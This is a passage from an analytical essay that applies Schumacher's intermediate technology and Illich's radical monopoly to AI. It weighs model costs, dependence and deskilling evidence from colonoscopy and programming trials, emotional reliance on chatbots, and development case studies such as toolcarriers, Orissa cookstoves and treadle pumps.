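The table applies these prices to one hypothetical office worker over 220 working days. In the "questions" rows, the worker asks 40 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens read and 2,000 written, including hidden reasoning. In the "agent" rows, the worker gives an agent ten jobs a day like Bien's. The subscription and server prices are also assumptions: $30 a month for the subscription, and $60,000 for a server that lasts four years, plus $18,000 a year for electricity and a technician's time.

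| Arrangement | Cost per worker per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $360 | $3,600 |
| Questions, Ergo (metered) | $70 | $700 |
| Questions, Opus 5.5 (metered) | $422 | $4,220 |
| Questions, Fable 5.2 (metered) | $845 | $8,450 |
| Agent, Ergo (metered) | $462–770 | $4,620–7,700 |
| Agent, Opus 5.5 (metered) | $2,288 | $22,880 |
| Own server shared by 30 staff | $1,100 | $11,000 |
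| Own server shared by 5 staff | $6,600 | $66,000 |

Schumacher's ceiling applies to equipment bought once, so the ten-year column is the fairer comparison. Ten years is a guess at how long a workplace lasts. For a worker on $50,000 a year, every arrangement except a server shared by five people is within the limit. For a clerk on $5,000, the subscription and the questions to Opus 5.5 are still within it, but an Opus 5.5 agent costs more than four times the limit. So the same product can be a £100 technology in one country and a £1,000 technology in another.

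These totals leave out the computer, the internet connection and the power supply. Schumacher described modern machines standing idle on rural industrial estates for lack of transport, materials and finance. Similarly, a hosted model is of little use to a clinic whose connection fails every afternoon. But the totals may also be too high, because prices have been falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5.

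Owning a server favours larger organisations because it costs much the same whether five people use it or thirty. A small clinic that wants its own model would do better to share a server with its neighbours. Reddy drew a similar conclusion from his village digesters.

Equipment cost per workplace is a flawed measure when the equipment is meant to save labour. Schumacher divided a fund by this cost to estimate how many jobs the fund would create. If a call centre gives 40 of its 100 staff an AI agent at $2,288 each and dismisses the other 60, its equipment cost per workplace is still low. This would not have satisfied Schumacher, who wanted aid to raise productivity without saving labour. Anyone using his measure for AI also needs to report the number of jobs before and after the AI is introduced.

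### Cheap to use and enormously expensive to make

Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

Data centres cost far more than any single training run. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. A related deal gives Anthropic access to up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The spending covers running models as well as training them.

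The low price and the huge investment depend on each other. A commitment of $10 billion a year comes to $10,000 per worker if a million people use the models and $100 if 100 million do, so the developer can sell the product cheaply only if it finds a vast number of customers. The egg-carton machines that were too big for Zambia had the same problem. Only a handful of companies can raise $10 billion a year.

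Ownership is even more concentrated than one would guess from the number of products. Amazon sells Ergo as an alternative to closed models like Claude, but it has committed up to $33 billion to Claude's developer, Anthropic, whose models run in Amazon's data centres. Amazon therefore earns money whichever of the two a customer picks.

Frontier AI meets Schumacher's test of equipment cost, which he wrote for the people who use a machine, because a small office can use a frontier model at a cost he would have accepted. Producing the model is far from a £100 technology. Schumacher also asked that production be simple and rely mainly on local materials, and the production of a frontier model meets neither condition.

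Schumacher also argued for small-scale operation because human knowledge is patchy, and people who try things on a small scale do less damage when they are wrong. A thousand small offices lose this protection if they all rely on one hosted model, because a faulty update reaches all of them on the same day and they will tend to make the same mistakes. Deployers can't detect this risk from what they pay to use the model.

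### Large tools that Illich accepted

Illich wrote that a convivial society could include some large tools and some central production. He expected some countries to keep generating electricity centrally, at least for a time. Even the bicycle, his favourite machine, needs ball bearings and pneumatic tyres, which hardly anyone can make at home.

Illich asked whether the public could control a tool. He rejected some large systems regardless of who owned them, including motorway networks, strip mines, compulsory school systems and powerful long-range transmitters.

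Illich's telephone and mail examples apply only partly to AI. They show that a centrally run tool can still serve purposes that users choose, but telephone and mail systems carry messages composed by other people. A hosted model composes the reply itself, and one company's training decisions affect what millions of people read. That makes it partly like television, where a few programmers decide what everyone can watch. A chatbot user has more say than a viewer, since she picks the subject and can argue with the answer.

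An open-weight model on the user's own machine is closer to the bicycle. A large industry makes it, but the maker has no part in how she uses it afterward. The comparison is weaker for repair, since a village mechanic can mend a bicycle but very few people can retrain a large model.

The mail example also raises a difficulty in Illich's own work. In one chapter of *Tools for Conviviality* he praises the mails as a convivial institution, and in another he lists them among those that have passed through both watersheds. Both statements can be true if a system with a convivial structure can still grow too big, but he never explained how a postal service does so. In a note to *Energy and Equity*, Illich says he left messages out of his argument about traffic and was preparing a separate study of mail delivery, which he gave up to write *Medical Nemesis*, his book on medicine. He therefore never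 worked out a threshold for communication, the case closest to AI.

### Intermediate AI and the gap to the frontier

In *Schumacher in the age of generative AI* (2024), David Berry and Jeff Stockman proposed an "intermediate" AI, modelled on Schumacher's intermediate technology. By Schumacher's definition, it would have to be much more productive than working without AI and much cheaper than a frontier system, and local people would have to be able to run and maintain it.

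Schumacher's book gives some reason to think engineers can scale down an industrial process. He cited small ammonia plants that cost about $30,000 per ton of daily capacity, compared with $50,000 for a conventional plant. He also quoted the Indian economist D. R. Gadgil on three ways to develop intermediate technology: improve a traditional technique, adapt an advanced one, or design something new for local conditions. Many small AI models come from the second route, because developers often train them on the output of larger models. These small models still depend on somebody paying to develop the larger ones.

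It is now fairly clear how good such a model can be, at least for software and office work. Amazon (2026) published a comparison when it released Ergo on 1 December. Some of the tests are public, and others use private tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training data. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ergo (open-weight) | Inkling 2 Small (open-weight) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
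|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (private) | 65.4 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Very long coding tasks (private) | 20.5 | 6.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE, coding (public) | 74.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 2.9 | 61.2 |
| GDPval-AA, professional work (public) | 86.2 | 88.4 | 90.8 |

The gap is small for ordinary professional work, and Ergo is slightly ahead on DeepSWE. Opus 5.5 scores about three times as high on very long tasks and scientific work. Ergo also beat the previous generation of closed models on the private coding tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.8. An organisation that was content with those models could switch to an open-weight model and lose little.

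Amazon has an interest in the result, and it ran many of the tests itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Ergo on most of the public tests but lost to it on all the private ones. Ergo may be better at unfamiliar work, or Amazon may have built a model that suits Amazon's tasks. A hospital should test the candidates on its own letters and records before relying on either set of scores. It also needs to find out what hardware each model requires, since an open-weight model can still be too large for any machine the hospital can afford.

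Whether the better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on the private coding test, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), which puts Opus 5.5 at roughly $14. Over 100 tasks, a company would pay about $1,270 more for Opus 5.5 and get about 20 more successes, or about $64 per extra success. If each failed task takes up two hours of an engineer's time, Opus 5.5 is cheaper when the engineer earns $60 an hour, but Ergo is cheaper at $10 an hour. Schumacher would have recognised this reasoning, since the right equipment depends on the price of labour.

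A pass rate leaves out some differences that matter to a deployer. In Bien's podcast job, Opus 5.5 asked whether to leave a personal topic out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one company's team was moving elsewhere, which Opus 5.5 missed. Bien decided that Opus 5.5 was worth three to five times the price for his purposes. A clinic handling patients' records might value a model that asks first even more, but it would need many more than one trial to tell which model does.

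## Dependency and the loss of alternatives

Bien could choose between Opus 5.5 and Ergo because several companies sell models that can summarise a podcast. He could also have written the summary himself. Illich cared more about the freedom to do without a product than about the choice between brands, and he thought people usually noticed too late that they had lost that freedom.

### Radical monopoly

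In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. Illich's example is Coca-Cola, which could take over the soft-drink market in Nicaragua by being the only maker to use modern advertising. Nicaraguans would then have only one brand of soft drink, but they could still drink water or beer. In a radical monopoly, a whole type of product becomes so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it. Coca-Cola would have a radical monopoly only if people could no longer quench their thirst with anything else.

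Illich's main example was the car, which had practically ruled out walking and cycling in Los Angeles. This was true whether people drove Chevrolets or Fords, and a court that broke up General Motors would not have restored the right to walk.

Illich uses undertakers in Mexico to show how such a monopoly forms. A generation earlier, families had held the wake, the funeral and the dinner themselves, and had needed only a gravedigger and a priest. The first funeral homes struggled to find clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the church service and embalming. By the time Illich wrote, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory, but only after the alternatives had already become difficult.

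A product is a radical monopoly only if it serves a pressing need and has displaced the ways people used to meet that need for themselves. Popularity alone is not enough, so a chatbot does not qualify just because most students like it. A council's benefits chatbot would qualify if residents could no longer claim by letter, by telephone or in person, even if ten companies competed to supply it.

Illich wanted protection against radical monopoly even where the majority was happy with the service. This looks like overruling people for their own good, since families who hired undertakers may have preferred them. His defenders can answer that the majority's choice takes options away from everyone else. Once funeral homes control the cemeteries, a family that wants to bury its own dead may have nowhere to do it.

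The usual remedies for monopoly can make a radical monopoly worse. Illich pointed out that when consumers organise to get safer and more durable cars, they also get more and wider roads, and walking becomes harder. Similarly, cheap, reliable AI models that are easy to swap would free a hospital from dependence on any one supplier, but they would also make it more likely that the hospital closes the desks and drops the training that let it work without AI.

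### Four kinds of dependence

People who worry about dependence on AI may mean any of four things, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

| Dependence | What would show it | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| On a supplier | Work stops or gets much worse when one company withdraws or changes its product, although others sell similar ones | Usually, at an exit cost: the time, money and lost service it takes to switch or stop |
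| On a type of tool | People cannot meet a need without some product of this kind, whoever makes it | Only if someone restores the alternatives, which individuals can rarely do alone |
| From a skill no longer practised | People do worse unaided than they did before, or than similar people who work without the tool | Probably, with practice, as long as somebody can still teach the skill |
| Emotional or decisional reliance | People become distressed, or cannot make ordinary decisions, when the tool is unavailable | Uncertain, and likely to depend on what other support they have |

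A person or organisation can have one kind of dependency without the others. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines depends little on the supplier, but its doctors may still get out of practice. A translator who pays for one company's model but could work well without it depends on the supplier only if she has built her working day around that model. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may not have lost any skills.

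### When a supplier withdraws or changes a model

Dependence on a supplier is the easiest kind to observe, because suppliers withdraw and change their products. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other providers, and its customers had a substitute within days, because it offered them a Google model at a discount and let those with their own Anthropic accounts connect them.

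When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users had a newer model and could have switched to several other companies, but they wanted the model they knew. A comparison of prices and test scores would not have shown what they stood to lose.

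A supplier can also change how a product behaves while keeping it on sale. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from doing erotic role-play. Users complained that their companions had turned cold or become strangers. The company restored the old behaviour the following month, but only for people who had signed up before the change.

In two of these cases, users got the product back by complaining loudly and in large numbers. A small clinic could not count on that. Its position would be more like Windsurf's, and it would need a substitute ready. But Windsurf sold software to programmers, who could switch models by changing a setting. A hospital that had written its procedures and trained its staff around one model would probably take far longer to switch.

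### Whether doctors lose a skill they stop using

Deskilling occurs when a person or profession loses the ability to do a task unaided after a tool takes it over. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

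Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for marking suspected growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

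The study has no control group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the same time could explain the fall. The most likely explanation is a heavier workload. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors would find less. He also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

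Two details in the results are also reasons for caution. The biggest fall, 12.1 points, came at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, which could happen if an unusually good three months were followed by an ordinary three. And there was little change in the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across.

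| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. If AI makes doctors look less carefully, the effect may wear off once they know they no longer have its help.

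The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. A loss as large as the 31% fall in Poland therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two teams measured different things. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The others had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could have hidden some deskilling.

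Evidence from the rest of medicine is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep measuring how well their doctors work without AI, but no good reason yet to assume that AI permanently damages their skill. Neither trial included doctors who had learned the procedure with AI from the start, who would have no earlier skill to recover.

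### Whether people learn a skill they have never had

Experiments with learners can be stricter because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, 52 mostly junior engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had an AI assistant during the task averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who worked by hand averaged 67%. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The group with AI finished the task about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant.

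Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. The groups that let it write or fix most of the code, twelve people in all, averaged under 40%. The groups that asked it for explanations or only about concepts, another twelve people, averaged at least 65%, close to the people who had no AI. But participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember after a month on the job.

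*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this trial with others that tested people without AI after they had used it. The table adds a university trial whose abstract appears in Bartanen (2026), *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* The last column converts each effect into the percentile where an average participant, otherwise at the 50th, would score after using AI, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

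| Participants | What they did | Effect in standard deviations | New rank from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 programmers (Shen and Tamkin) | Learned a code library | −0.74 | 23rd |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Did tasks with AI, then without | −0.42 | 34th |
| 2,379 undergraduates | Took courses with an AI tutor (final grades) | −0.37 | 36th |
| 117 people (Fan and colleagues) | Wrote essays with ChatGPT | No detectable difference in knowledge | 50th |
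| 211 people (Contractor and Reyes) | Studied with an assistant, then sat a supervised test | +0.27 | 61st |

Contractor and Reyes found that most of the gain was still there a week later. The lasting gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, but the pattern recurs often enough that it would be sensible for a school to act on it.

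The university trial also produced a result closer to Illich's concern: students with access to the AI tutor took much less part in their course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university. The readings and exercises were still available, but if students neglected them because the tutor seemed quicker, a university might later cut them for lack of use, leaving students with no alternative to the tutor.

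The few results for schools are mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the November edition of a Stanford University review, found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools. In March, Fesler and colleagues had concluded that AI improved students' mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had it, but had mixed effects when they worked without it. They thought tutors that give step-by-step reasoning were more promising than general chatbots. That case looked weaker by November, when Meltzer (2026), reporting on the new edition in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, wrote that most AI tools do not help students learn and that tools made for education are not necessarily better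 than general ones. Students benefited most when they used AI to understand and practise concepts.

More favourable summaries exist, but some are unreliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of research on AI in education. All were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. The economist David Deming's optimism is more credible because he started out doubtful. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he describes reading more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and finding some cause for optimism. At the start of the year, the few good studies he could find had shown that AI without guardrails harmed learning. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, likewise contrasts the harm to college students' grades with a study in which a little AI-powered mathematics practice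 may have helped struggling middle schoolers.

A school needs to check for dependence among its own pupils, because a general answer about AI would not settle the matter for them. It can test them without the tool at intervals, but it also needs to compare their scores with those of similar pupils who did not have the tool, since children's scores rise over a school year anyway.

### Reliance on a chatbot for comfort and decisions

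Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, the largest body of evidence on emotional and decisional reliance on AI. They graded reliance on four levels. At the lowest level, the AI is one resource among many and the person functions normally without it. At the mild level, people check it habitually or feel uneasy without it. At the moderate level, they have difficulty functioning and become distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, they cannot get through the day without it.

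Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations at the moderate and severe levels more closely. In one group of severe cases, users consulted the model dozens or hundreds of times in a conversation about medicine, law, parenting and work, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limit and came back after saying they would act alone. Across all 3,850 conversations, most people still had some support elsewhere, but for a substantial share, other support had collapsed or the conversation showed no sign of any.

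Sharma and colleagues treat reliance as a warning sign rather than a harm in itself, because conversations with more reliance also had more potential to distort what users believed or did. They found signs of actual distortion much less often. Users had apparently taken on a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and had acted in a way they seemed to regret in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

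The study cannot show that the chatbot made anyone dependent. Someone whose marriage and health are failing may turn to a chatbot because they have lost other support, and would have been in difficulty anyway. Researchers can also learn little from a single conversation about the rest of a person's life. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. To test whether chatbots cause dependency, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, ideally with some randomly assigned not to use a chatbot.

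Such a study could also show whether people recover. The protests over GPT-4o provide little evidence on this because OpenAI restored the model, which ended the users' immediate problem with the supplier but left their reliance on it unchanged.

### The objection from the division of labour

Most people cannot make candles, mill flour or set a broken leg, and few of them mind. They depend on others for nearly everything they use and are far richer for it. By this reasoning, losing a skill to a machine is no worse than losing it to another trade, and studies of deskilling measure the loss of skills that nobody needs to keep. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing any power. They think the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge it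 by their own values or to act on those values.

Illich accepted some specialisation. He wrote that people can understand what a goldsmith does without being able to do it. He objected to specialisation carried so far that most of what people need to know comes from what somebody else has designed and can force on them.

The best reply to the objection is that dependence matters when people cannot leave, when they need the lost skill to check the tool, or when the supplier can change the terms. Replacing candles with light bulbs raises none of these problems. A household can buy bulbs from many makers and keep a few candles in a drawer. Anyone can see when a bulb has gone out, and no maker can alter a bulb after selling it.

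AI in colonoscopy is a harder case. A supporter of the division of labour would say that patients want their adenomas found and do not care whether the doctor or the machine finds them. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *g* be the percentage points by which AI raises detection above the doctors' old unaided rate, *l* the points by which their unaided rate falls after they get used to it, and *u* the share of examinations they still do without it. Patients as a group are better off if:

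*(1 − u) × g > u × l*, or *u < g ÷ (g + l)*

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the unaided rate falls by 6 points, as it did in Poland, AI raises detection overall as long as doctors do fewer than 57% of examinations without it. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had already lowered unaided detection in such trials, which would make AI look better than it is. If the loss there was also the full 6 points, the true gain would be 2.1 points and the limit would drop to 26%. In the Polish centres, doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, AI brought those centres no gain to offset the loss.

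The objection is therefore right that a clinic that uses AI for nearly every patient may benefit overall, even if its doctors get worse without it. Experienced doctors, at least, can also still go back to working without AI if the Norwegian result is right and unaided performance recovers once the AI is gone.

The reply is stronger because doctors need to be able to check the tool. A missed adenoma leaves no sign on the screen, and the patient may learn of it only years later. Pedersen and colleagues note that their system may not recognise abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because its training images may not have covered it. Those patients need a doctor who still searches the whole bowel. The supplier can also change the software, and doctors who had stopped looking for themselves would have trouble noticing that a new version found less. The clinic therefore has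 reason to keep doing some examinations without the tool, mainly as a check on it, and a small share could be done this way with little harm to patients.

The same reasoning applies to the junior programmers, whose largest loss was in debugging, the skill they would need to check an AI system's code. A company can use automated tests or another model for some of that checking, but it still needs people to judge whether the tests cover what matters. If beginners stop learning to find faults, it is unclear where the company will find them.

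### When everyone may refuse but nobody can afford to

So far the choice has belonged to one clinic, school or person, but people can also lose alternatives because of choices that others make. Illich noticed that many more people are against cars than are against driving them. Each driver thinks one more car makes no difference and feels no less free behind the wheel, but people who would rather walk lose out.

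The same can happen in an office without any rule that staff must use AI. Suppose each employee can write eight reports in an eight-hour day without AI and twelve with it. The manager lets everyone choose whether to use it and sets the daily target at the team's average. If nobody uses AI, the target is eight. If half the team does, the target rises to ten, and anyone who refuses has to work ten hours to meet it. If nine in ten use it, the target is 11.6, and anyone who still refuses has to work more than eleven and a half hours. The last person to give in will appear to have chosen freely, because the manager never required anyone to use AI.

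Anthropic's account of the programming trial describes the same pressure on junior staff, who may use AI to finish as fast as possible when time is short and learn less as a result. The employer gets the reports immediately, but the employee bears most of the loss later, when she is less able to work without the tool or take a job where it is not available.

Illich found a similar process in schooling. He thought schools gained their monopoly less through truancy laws than through discrimination against the unschooled, teachers' control of the tools for learning, and public money that paid only for certified teachers. An office could make AI unavoidable in similar ways, for example by accepting only forms so long that few people would complete them unaided.

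Teachers cannot yet set homework on the assumption that every student uses AI. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a nationally representative American survey from 2025 in which 54% of middle and high school students said they used it for school. But that share could rise quickly, and students who want to write their own essays would then have to compete for marks with students who use AI to write theirs.

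Individuals can do little about this alone, so Illich wanted procedures by which anyone who felt threatened by compulsory consumption could claim protection. As with speed limits, he wanted the people affected to decide what to forbid. The Los Angeles moratorium on student use of AI is a blunt form of such protection. While it lasts, no teacher in the district can assume that pupils use AI, and a pupil who doesn't use it is at no disadvantage in class. But the moratorium also stops pupils from asking AI to explain concepts, which is the use best supported by evidence.

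## What happened in development projects

Aid agencies and engineers spent decades trying these criteria on farm tools, stoves and pumps before anyone thought of applying them to AI. Unlike an office worker facing a rising target, villagers could usually refuse the new equipment without losing much, and many did. Their choices help show whether equipment that was cheap, small and easy to repair also met their needs.

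### Toolcarriers

A wheeled toolcarrier is an animal-drawn frame on wheels that can be fitted with a plough, seeder, weeder or cart body. Engineers hoped it would do much of a tractor's work at a lower price and without fuel. It looked like a good example of intermediate technology, and many farmers already owned the oxen to pull it.

Starkey's *Perfected yet rejected* follows three decades of attempts to promote the toolcarrier, in some fifty designs, in more than thirty countries. By the late 1980s manufacturers had made about 10,000 toolcarriers, but hardly any farmers had used one for several years as the multipurpose implement its designers intended. Most of the machines were used as simple carts or abandoned. A 1988 CTA news item about the book, also titled *Perfected yet rejected*, sums up the machine as "an engineering success, but a farming failure".

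Farmers had good reasons to refuse. The toolcarrier was heavy, hard to turn in a small field and awkward to convert from one job to another. If a farmer's only frame broke, he lost his plough, seeder and cart at once. For the same money or less, he could buy separate tools one at a time, starting with the one he needed most.

Engineers knew that wheeled toolcarriers were expensive. *Animal Drawn Multi-Purpose Tool Carriers*, a 1982 paper in the archive of ICRISAT, an international crop research institute in India, acknowledges that only a few West African countries had adopted the machines successfully, but judges them economically and technically viable in dryland farming. *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier*, a 1985 article whose subtitle calls the machine "an appropriate mechanization", admits that it had not saved enough time to justify the large investment. A later account published by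 FAO, the United Nations food agency, says toolcarriers are ideal for one system of raised beds and furrows but too expensive for many farmers, and describes simpler bullock-drawn implements for the same work.

The engineers went wrong partly by comparing the toolcarrier with a tractor, which cost much more. Few of these farmers were about to buy a tractor. They compared the toolcarrier with the plough and cart they already had.

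The enthusiasm lasted so long because most of the published reports came from research stations, where the machines worked well on level fields with trained staff and strong animals. Starkey argues that more open discussion, and more farmers taking part in the research, could have prevented the repeated disappointments. He relied on records and accounts from governments, projects and manufacturers rather than a survey of farmers, so the exact rate of abandonment is unknown. But his evidence covered thirty years and thirty countries, so he would probably have found a successful programme if there had been one.

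### Cookstoves in Orissa

Researchers have much better evidence on cookstoves because they could compare people who received a stove with similar people who did not. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) examines a stove programme in the Indian state of Orissa, now Odisha. It cites a World Health Organization estimate that smoke from household cooking fires kills 4.3 million people a year.

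Gram Vikas, a well-regarded local charity, had funding to help about 15,000 households build an improved stove. It chose a mud stove with an enclosed fire, room for two pots and a chimney. In laboratory tests the stove used less wood and produced less indoor smoke than a traditional one. It cost about $12.50, and the household paid about 75 cents of that and supplied mud and labour. A local mason could build it, and the family could maintain it by filling cracks and clearing the chimney. The stove met the movement's criteria for price, materials and upkeep about as well as any stove could.

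The study covered 2,575 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village picked the first third of households, who could build their stoves from September 2006. A second lottery picked another third, who could build theirs from May 2009, and the rest had to wait until the end of the study. Because the order was random, later differences between lottery winners and losers should be due to the stoves. The researchers followed the households for four years, much longer than earlier trials had.

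More than 70% of the first winners built a stove within six months. Over the whole period, winners were 62 percentage points more likely than the others to have one of the new stoves, but only 36 points more likely to have one in good condition. They also kept using their old stoves. The table shows how winners differed from the other households. Those other households cooked an average of 2.3 meals a week on any low-polluting stove in good condition. Carbon monoxide in their main cook's breath, an indicator of how much smoke she has recently inhaled, averaged 7.1 parts per million.

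| Year after construction | Extra meals a week on a good low-polluting stove | Difference in carbon monoxide (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | −0.53 |
| Second | 3.6 | −0.17 |
| Third | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | +0.10 |

In the first year cooks inhaled about 7.5% less smoke by this measure, a difference significant only at the lenient 10% level. By the second year the researchers could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. They found no improvement in the cooks' lung function, in birth weights, or in how often women and children fell ill. The combined effect across all the cooks' health measures was less than 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.03 either way, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely.

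Households used as much wood and spent as long cooking as before. They also made 2.4 more stove repairs a year, which took about half an hour in total. Yet 89% of owners said they would recommend the stove, and most believed it saved fuel. If Gram Vikas had relied on a satisfaction survey, it would have concluded that the programme was working.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to falling use and poor upkeep. That explains the third year well. It is less convincing for the second and fourth years, when households used the stoves at least as much as in the first but smoke still did not clearly fall. Gram Vikas had carried out a round of repairs shortly before the fourth-year surveys. Improper use may be part of the reason, since only about 60% of people with a stove in good condition said they used it properly, and an uncovered pot hole or a dirty chimney lets smoke into the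 room. The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out a later fall as large as the first year's.

An earlier trial in Guatemala suggests that better upkeep can reduce exposure to smoke. Its stoves cost between $100 and $150, and fieldworkers inspected them every week and arranged repairs. Women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%. But their lung function did not improve, and the fall in doctor-diagnosed pneumonia among children was not statistically significant in the unadjusted data. Smoke levels may have to fall further before health improves much.

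The Orissa stove was convivial by Illich's definition, since families could use it as much or as little as they wished. But cleaner air was mainly the charity's goal. Hanna and colleagues cite other research in which women, and especially men, showed little interest in the health benefits of a stove and would pay very little for one. A family that expects little benefit from a clean chimney has little reason to keep clearing it.

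### Treadle pumps

Buyers of the treadle pump wanted the water it supplied and paid for the pump themselves. The user steps up and down on two pedals to draw water from a shallow well. The pump suits the plains of Bangladesh, eastern India and southern Nepal, where groundwater often lies within a few metres of the surface and many farms are smaller than a hectare. International Development Enterprises (IDE), an American non-profit, promotes the pump, and private manufacturers make it.

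*Pedaling out of Poverty* (Shah, Alam and colleagues, 2000) reports that the cheapest bamboo treadle pump cost about $12, and a metal or concrete one cost between $25 and $35 with its well and frame. IDE's chairman, Paul Polak, put the price of the smallest diesel pump with a well at $500. A small farmer could also buy water from a neighbour who owned a diesel pump, but the neighbour set the price.

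IDE estimated that all makers together had sold 1.3 million pumps in Bangladesh since the mid-1980s, including replacements. Shah and colleagues checked this figure against a 1993 survey of manufacturers, which estimated production at 155,000 a year. They concluded that farmers had probably bought more than a million and were still using 700,000 to 800,000. In eastern India and Nepal, where IDE saw a market for ten million, sales had reached only about 200,000.

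IDE also said that each pump added $100 a year to a poor household's net income. The other estimates are roughly similar but vary widely.

| Estimate | How the researchers made it | Gain in net income |
|---|---|---|
| IDE | Promoter's claim | $100 a year per household |
| Nepal, 100 buyers | Farmers recalled their accounts before and after buying | Up to $70 a year for about 40% of households, $70–110 for another 40%, more for the rest |
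| Bangladesh, 1991 | Estimated returns on irrigated crops | $120–440 per hectare for each crop |
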